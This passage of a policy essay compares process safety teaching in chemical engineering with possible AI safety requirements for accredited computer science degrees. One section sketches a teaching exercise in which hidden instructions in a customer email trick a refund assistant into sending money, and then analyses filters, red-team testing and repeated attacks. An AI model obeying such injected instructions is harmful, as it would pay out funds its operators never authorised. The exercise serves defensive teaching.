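By the same calculation, the clause can't explain much of the decline in EPA's figures. By 2023, 11 classes had graduated since the first reviews, or about 28% of a workforce with 40-year careers. On the original assumptions, teaching them process safety would reduce accidents by less than 3%, but the 2023 count was about a third below the decade's average. The increase in reports to the Chemical Safety Board doesn't show that the teaching failed either, because a small benefit would not be visible in a rise that large.

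The figures for mistakes and for the importance of knowledge are guesses. A much larger effect would be easier to detect. If accidents fell by 15%, researchers would need only about 320 accidents in each period to have an even chance of detecting the fall. But they would still have to separate the effect of teaching from changes in regulation, production, equipment and reporting.

### Does the employer matter more than the degree?

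Many engineers would say they learned process safety at work. Conlin and Nicholls asked IChemE members where they found help developing their competence, and the most important sources included technical literature, employers' training, coaching, regulators and professional networks. Members were also more likely to look to their employer than to IChemE for the standard they had to meet. This fits the American poll, in which 40% of readers had no process safety teaching at university. Any of them who became competent must have learned later.

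Engineers continue to study the basics after graduation. Between 2019 and 2022, IChemE recorded 1,580 attendances at its process safety courses. The most popular courses covered LOPA, HAZOP, human factors and the fundamentals of process safety. More than half of the IChemE members who attended were associate members, a grade that many hold before they become chartered. Some were probably filling gaps left by their degrees, and others may have wanted more advanced training in methods they already knew.

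The EC2000 study gives some evidence against the claim that students learn little of practical value in class. Clear teaching, contact with instructors and active learning had the strongest links with graduates' self-rated abilities. Internships also helped, but their effects were smaller. The study measured general engineering abilities and didn't cover process safety, so it can't settle the argument.

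Employers also differ greatly. At least 190 of the 492 respondents to IChemE's survey said process safety competence was not a high priority for their employer. Conlin and Nicholls say many more chemical engineers now work for small and medium-sized companies than 20 or 30 years ago. A large company may have specialists who can teach new recruits, but at T2 nobody knew enough about reactive hazards to teach anyone else.

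Employers therefore probably matter more than the degree for most engineers, but the degree could matter a great deal at a company like T2. Graduates who join a company with no specialists most need to know when to ask for expert help, and departments can't predict which students will join one.

Good company training is also a poor reason for universities to neglect process safety, because engineers who already know the basics should be able to start on more advanced work sooner.

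### A study of engineers at work

Researchers could learn much more by testing engineers' decisions than by waiting for accidents. AIChE could recruit departments that don't yet require every student to carry out a hazard study on an unfamiliar process. It would offer them teaching materials and an industrial mentor, and draw lots to decide which half would start the exercise immediately and which half would start three years later.

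The researchers would follow students who graduated before the second group of departments introduced the exercise. Two and five years after graduation, these engineers would carry out an ordinary design review with a hidden hazard, as in the classroom trial suggested earlier. Markers would grade the reviews blind and would also record whether each engineer proposed a workable safeguard.

This study would be fairly small. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.36 standard deviations, the average difference in the EC2000 study, researchers would need about 120 engineers in each group if the engineers' results were independent. Graduates of the same department tend to resemble each other, which might double that number. Twelve departments in each group, with 20 graduates from each, would then be about enough, for a total of 480 engineers plus some extra to allow for people dropping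 out.

The researchers should also record how much process safety training each employer provided. If the exercise made a difference only among engineers whose employers taught them little, the degree would mainly be making up for training they did not get at work. If the difference was gone after five years even in that group, the case for requiring the exercise would be much weaker.

Companies could help researchers connect engineers' competence with plant safety by sharing records of smaller events, such as relief valves opening or reactors exceeding their temperature limits. These happen much more often than explosions. Companies could also record what each engineer recommended in hazard reviews and whether managers acted on it. Researchers could then tell whether an engineer had missed a hazard or had found it but failed to get the money to fix it.

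## Could computer science degrees adopt a similar requirement for AI safety?

Yes, and ABET is already considering a rule that comes close, which would require every accredited computing degree to cover "the responsible use of artificial intelligence". But ABET doesn't currently require computer science students to learn about AI, and accreditation may not reach many of the people who build the most powerful systems.

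*Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) describes AI safety teaching as helping students recognise the common ways AI systems fail, plan tests for those failures and propose remedies. It separates this from AI ethics, which deals with values and effects on society. A computer science department can teach a lot of AI ethics and almost no AI safety, just as a chemical engineering department can teach laboratory safety without process safety.

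### What ABET requires of computing degrees

ABET has separate rules for computing and engineering degrees. Its *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs* (2025) requires every accredited computing degree to cover security and privacy, and the effects of computing on individuals, organizations and society. Graduates must be able to make "informed judgments in computing practice based on legal and ethical principles".

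Computer science degrees must also meet their own criteria, which list algorithms, programming languages, operating systems, networking and several other subjects, but not AI.

An AI safety clause would be harder to write than the hazards clause was, because an accredited computer science degree can leave out AI. Chemical engineering students were already designing processes, so professors could add the study of hazards to work that every student did. In computer science, ABET would have to require degrees to cover some AI as well, or apply the clause only where students use AI in a project.

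Some educators want the first of these changes for other reasons. *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (2025), a report on expert roundtables, recommends making a foundational AI course part of the computing core instead of an advanced elective.

ABET's rules kept AIChE from writing proficiency into the hazards clause for chemical engineering, but a computing rule could require students to be able to find hazards. Each set of computing criteria adds an ability that graduates must have, and departments must assess whether students attain it.

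### Another seven words

The general computing criteria require degrees to cover the "techniques, skills, and tools" that computing practice needs. CSAB proposes criteria for computing degrees, as AIChE does for chemical engineering. Its *Approved and Proposed Computing Criteria Changes* (2026) would add "including the responsible use of artificial intelligence" after "tools". The new phrase happens to have the same form as "including the hazards associated with these processes" in the chemical engineering requirement.

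However, its place among the tools suggests a narrower purpose. A department could probably comply by teaching students to check code written by an AI assistant and to say when they have used one. A student could learn these useful habits and still connect an AI system to a company's payment software without asking what might go wrong.

CSAB (2026) expects a final decision in autumn 2027, after a year of public comment. If the clause then follows the usual timetable, reviews under it would begin in autumn 2028. Full reviews can be six years apart, so some departments might not have one under the clause until 2033–34.

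A separate set of criteria would apply to degrees with "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" or similar words in the title. These criteria would require 42 credit hours of AI and computing, and the last of their seven fundamental topics is "Secure, ethical, and responsible AI". CSAB (2026) expected ABET's computing delegates to approve them on November 6, 2026, for use from autumn 2027. The result had apparently not been publicly announced by early December.

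The October 2025 draft required graduates of these degrees to be able to "design and implement" AI-based solutions. The 2026 version changed this to "design, implement, and evaluate". The added word could do more for safety than the phrase about responsible AI, because departments have to assess this ability and evaluation can include testing how a system fails. But evaluation can also mean only measuring how often the system is right.

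### What the curriculum guidelines recommend

Professors also have a much more detailed document, *Computer Science Curricula 2023* (CS2023), from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the IEEE Computer Society and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). ACM (2025) sets out 270 hours of core teaching that every computer science graduate should receive. These include 18 hours on society, ethics and the profession, 12 on AI and six on security.

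Three of the 12 AI hours are for applications and social impact. In that time a professor is supposed to cover at least one use of AI, the pitfalls of generative models, fairness, trust, privacy, human oversight and sustainability. The core AI topics don't include alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend.

The closest match to hazard recognition is a suggested learning outcome in which students describe some ways generative models fail and how this could affect an application. Describing a failure is at the lowest level that Ford and colleagues used for process safety. The guidelines do advise professors to teach ethics alongside the technical methods it concerns, which is close to Louvar's idea of teaching safety in small doses.

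ACM expects every curriculum to include the core hours in its guidelines, but it can't penalize a department that leaves some out. Muzny, Ithier and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S*, could not find a documented case of a university applying the guidelines as a whole.

| Document | Must a department follow it? | Content closest to AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| ABET's general computing criteria | Yes, to be accredited | Security, privacy, social impact and ethical judgement |
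| ABET's computer science criteria | Yes, to be accredited in computer science | None |
| Draft change to the general criteria | Not before a decision in autumn 2027 | Responsible use of AI |
| New criteria for AI degrees | From autumn 2027 if approved, to be accredited in AI | Secure, ethical and responsible AI |
| CS2023 | No | Three hours on applications and social impact |

### Whom would a rule reach?

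A degree requirement affects only the people who take that degree. If a hazards clause had been in force early enough, it could have applied to four chemical engineers at T2, provided their degrees were accredited, but not to the chemist who ran the laboratory tests.

The equivalent share at an AI laboratory is hard to estimate. It depends on how many of the staff studied computing as undergraduates in the United States, and on whether their departments had ABET accreditation. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 40% took a first degree in the US, that half of those studied computer science, and that 40% of that half came from accredited departments:

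0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.08, or 8%

The real figures could be much higher or lower. ABET publishes a list of the programs it accredits, so a researcher could compare it with the career histories that laboratory staff post online.

There is reason to expect a lower share than in chemical engineering, because licensing gives engineering departments a reason to seek accreditation. *Reshaping Undergraduate Computer Science Education in the Generative AI Era* (2026) points out that computing has no widely accepted system like civil engineering's for making a human professional explicitly accountable for their work. A computing department therefore probably loses less by ignoring ABET.

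ABET also has criteria for master's degrees in computing, which require students' overall education to include the topics in the undergraduate criteria for their discipline. An AI safety clause in the undergraduate computer science criteria would therefore extend to accredited master's degrees in the subject. The computing criteria have no section on doctorates, so the clause would not cover a physicist who learned machine learning during a PhD.

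An ABET requirement also wouldn't cover people who studied abroad at universities that ABET doesn't accredit. The US still produces more computing and technology graduates than most countries, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that numbers were growing faster in countries such as Turkey, Brazil and Mexico.

The criteria for AI degrees would reach few students at first. In April 2026, Muzny and colleagues found 73 AI majors, up from 62 at the end of January, among 569 institutions that together produce 86% of US computer science graduates. Many more institutions offered AI as a minor, a certificate or a concentration within another degree, and the new criteria would not cover those.

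Federal policy could also make accreditors more cautious. *How Will Trump's New Rule Change Programmatic Accreditation?* (Blake, 2026) describes regulations that take effect in July 2027. Accreditors of particular kinds of degree will have to be more independent of related trade groups if they want federal recognition, and can no longer depend on those groups for money, staff or offices. The rule affects ABET only if ABET needs that recognition. But critics of the present system complain that professional groups add unnecessary standards and raise the cost of college, and they could say the same about a new AI requirement.

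### AI safety courses and ethics courses

Tan and colleagues reviewed a non-exhaustive selection of AI safety courses. The university courses generally covered how AI models work and safety concepts such as robustness and alignment, and included some practice in evaluation. Stanford's undergraduate course has assignments and a final project, and a student-led course at Berkeley has two or three small projects. The reviewers' ratings of technical practice are rough. For example, they rate Princeton's seminar "limited", although they describe it as having coding projects that replicate or extend safety papers.

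The three researchers also evaluated their own seven-week elective at a Japanese university. Teams of students chose a risk, proposed ways to test for it and defended a remedy, but did no programming. Of 35 students, 19 answered a voluntary survey at the end, and 16 of them (84% of respondents, but 46% of the class) said they had at least somewhat achieved the goal of reasoning about ethics and safety. The researchers had no comparison group and did not test whether students could find a failure that nobody had pointed out.

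Harvard's first AI safety course was also popular. The 35 of 65 students who rated it gave it an average of 4.43 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for the department (Harvard, 2025). The head teaching assistant shared the course's material in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* so that other universities could run something similar, which is how SAChE began.

Other students learn about AI safety outside their degrees. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) is an eight-week reading group with no work between meetings. It is a good introduction, but the people who join are already interested, and a degree requirement would mainly serve students who aren't.

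Ethics courses are more common. *Do I Have to Take This Class?* (2025) reviewed 250 computer science degrees around the world and found that 33% required a course on computing ethics, while almost half of the universities didn't offer one. Muzny and colleagues found that 25 of the 66 AI majors they could analyse (38%) and 21 of the 87 AI minors (24%) required a course on AI ethics.

These figures suggest that a short requirement on AI safety would leave many students without a dedicated course. In chemical engineering, fewer than half of the departments surveyed required a dedicated process safety course more than a decade after the hazards clause took effect. The figures for the 250 degrees don't show that departments are breaking ABET's rules, because many of the degrees are outside the US and an accredited department can teach ethics within other courses.

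Counting ethics courses also does not measure how they affect graduates' work. To find out, researchers could give students an ordinary programming task with an undisclosed privacy problem and see whether those who had taken an ethics course were more likely to raise it. This would be much like the hazard recognition test proposed earlier for chemical engineers.

### Five conditions for a requirement

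Chemical engineering had a good deal in place before ABET adopted the hazards clause. The table compares the field in 1992, when SAChE began, and in 2011, when ABET approved the clause, with computing today. The facts come from the documents and histories described above, but the comparison between the two fields is an inference.

| Condition | Chemical engineering, 1992 | Chemical engineering, 2011 | Computing, 2026 |
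|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed methods | Industry reference works and a student textbook | SAChE had recommended eight topics, including a hazard identification method | Some standard tests, but disagreement about what "alignment" means |
| A society that writes criteria | AIChE, which had already formed CCPS | AIChE, which drafted the clause | CSAB, which has drafted two AI provisions |
| Accreditation that reaches practitioners | Chemical engineers, but not chemists | The same | Unknown share of AI developers |
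| Materials and trained teachers | A book of problems and workshops since 1989 | Modules, workshops and student certificates | Shared course materials, but too few AI teachers |
| Employers who reinforce the lesson | An industry alliance through CCPS | The same, though small companies could lack expertise | Experts at large AI companies; little known about other employers |

Computing has made the most progress on having a society ready to write the rule. CSAB says ABET made it the lead society for AI degrees in October 2024. If the first reviews take place in autumn 2027, the process will have taken three years, about the same as the time between the CSB's recommendation on T2 and the first reviews under the hazards clause.

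The methods are less settled. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reviews research in the field. The largest group of methods includes making classifiers resistant to noise, attacking models with misleading inputs, removing learned information from a model and improving how models perform on unfamiliar data. Other researchers build benchmarks or develop ways to verify that a system is safe. A professor could teach many of these methods now.

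Chemical engineers agree that a reactor should not explode, but it is less clear what counts as AI safety. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes subfields that share the word "alignment" but differ in their motives and scope. It also notes a criticism that researchers use benchmarks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) as substitutes for deciding what a system ought to do.

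Computing is also short of teachers. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, argues that US computer science departments don't have enough faculty to meet the demand for AI courses. SAChE also served a smaller discipline, with about 180 US departments, whereas Muzny and colleagues mapped 569 institutions. If workshops trained 25 professors a year, as SAChE's once did, reaching one professor at each institution would take almost 23 years. Online workshops would be faster, but if a requirement were adopted now, many departments would still have to find someone to teach it.

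### A hazard study for an AI system

Computer science degrees could adopt a practical safety requirement without first settling what alignment means. ABET already expects computing students to complete a major project. If the project uses AI, students could identify how the system might cause harm, test it and justify their safeguards, much as chemical engineering students can carry out a HAZOP on a plant they have designed.

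Suppose a team builds an assistant that reads customers' emails and issues refunds. One line of its study might look like this:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Deviation | An email contains hidden instructions to the assistant |
| Cause | Somebody wants a refund they are not owed |
| Consequence | The assistant sends the money |
| Safeguards | A filter for suspicious emails; human approval for refunds above $50 |
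| Test | Classmates write 200 emails intended to trick the assistant |

The team would also have to interpret the result. Even if none of the 200 emails succeeded, the true success rate for similar emails could be as high as about 1.5% at the usual 95% confidence level. A professor could mark it as a mistake if a student concluded that the system was safe because no email succeeded.

A second exercise could show why students should be careful when applying methods from chemical plants to AI. Suppose the assistant has two filters and each misses one bad email in 100. If they fail independently, as LOPA assumes, both will miss the same bad email one time in 10,000. But if both filters use the same underlying model, the second might miss half of what the first misses. One bad email in 200 would then get through, which is 50 times as many as LOPA predicts.

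A determined attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt has a one-in-200 chance of success, 200 independent attempts have about a 63% chance of at least one success. Unlike a stuck valve, an attacker looks for a system's weak point, so engineers who protect AI systems against attack need ideas from computer security as well as process safety.

Undergraduates could do this kind of work, and Tan and colleagues already ask students to plan similar tests. It wouldn't prepare them to solve the harder problems of alignment, just as one HAZOP doesn't make a student an expert on runaway reactions. But they would learn to ask what could go wrong before releasing something.

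### Is it too early?

Supporters of a requirement can point out that a short clause takes little effort to add and, like the one on hazards, can last for years. Computing already has a similar requirement to cover security and privacy. Attacks and defences change constantly, but the requirement doesn't become obsolete because it names no particular attack.

Sceptics can reply that accreditation is far too slow to keep up with AI. The CS2023 guidelines, which are updated about once a decade, give ChatGPT, Bard and DALL-E as examples of current systems, and Google has since renamed Bard. CS2023 acknowledges this problem in its AI section and tells professors to keep up with the field themselves. The roundtable experts also wanted the AI curriculum to stay flexible.

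The speed of change in AI is a good argument against requiring a detailed list of techniques, but a weaker one against requiring students to test the systems they build, because they can do that with whatever system is current. Only the teaching materials would need frequent updates.

A short requirement may not last, either. *Do I Have to Take This Class?* quotes an earlier version of ABET's ethics requirement that also named diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. The current version names only legal and ethical principles. If AI safety became associated with one side in politics, ABET might come under pressure to change a clause on it. Plain wording about testing for failures would probably be easier to defend than a broad term such as "responsible AI".

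The disagreement about methods is a more serious objection. If professors disagree on what students should be able to do, an evaluator can't easily tell an adequate course from a poor one, and a department could satisfy the clause with a lecture on almost anything. Evaluators already have this difficulty with process hazards, where the methods are much better established.

Supporters can answer that teaching materials can come before a requirement, as they did in chemical engineering, where SAChE supplied them for 19 years before ABET approved the hazards clause. Computing could start with shared projects, realistic failure cases and workshops for professors, then write a rule once departments knew what worked. The drawback is the delay, since required courses in process safety were still uncommon 14 years after SAChE began.

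A sensible compromise would be to start with the degrees that already teach AI. CSAB could define "evaluate" in their new criteria to include testing for harmful failures. If that worked, CSAB could propose the same task for computer science projects that use AI. The record in chemical engineering doesn't prove that this modest rule would make graduates more competent, but the rule would add little work, since students already have to do a project that somebody has to grade.

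### Would training at work be better?

The companies that build the most advanced systems hold much of the knowledge about them. In *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (boazbarak, 2025), the professor who taught the Harvard course said that speakers from OpenAI were easier for him to get. One reader was surprised, having heard of many AI safety programs that attracted speakers from across the field. Universities can therefore get some of this expertise, but a company can give its own staff details it would never put in a public lecture.

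Training at work would also reach people whom an undergraduate requirement would miss. An AI laboratory can train everyone who works on a model, including physicists, people with doctorates and graduates of foreign universities. It can use its own recent failures as examples and change the course within a month. For the small number of companies at the frontier, this is probably a better way to teach detailed safety practice than an undergraduate requirement.

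The quality of safety training at work depends on the employer. A company in a hurry to release a product may shorten the training or leave out examples that would justify a delay. Outsiders would struggle to judge the training unless the company let them see the material and test the staff.

A small company, such as a five-person firm that connects an AI model to a clinic's appointment system, may have nobody who knows how such systems fail. Like T2, it could not teach this to its staff. Its programmers would need to have learned it before they were hired, and for many of them the degree is the only place where somebody could have made sure they did.
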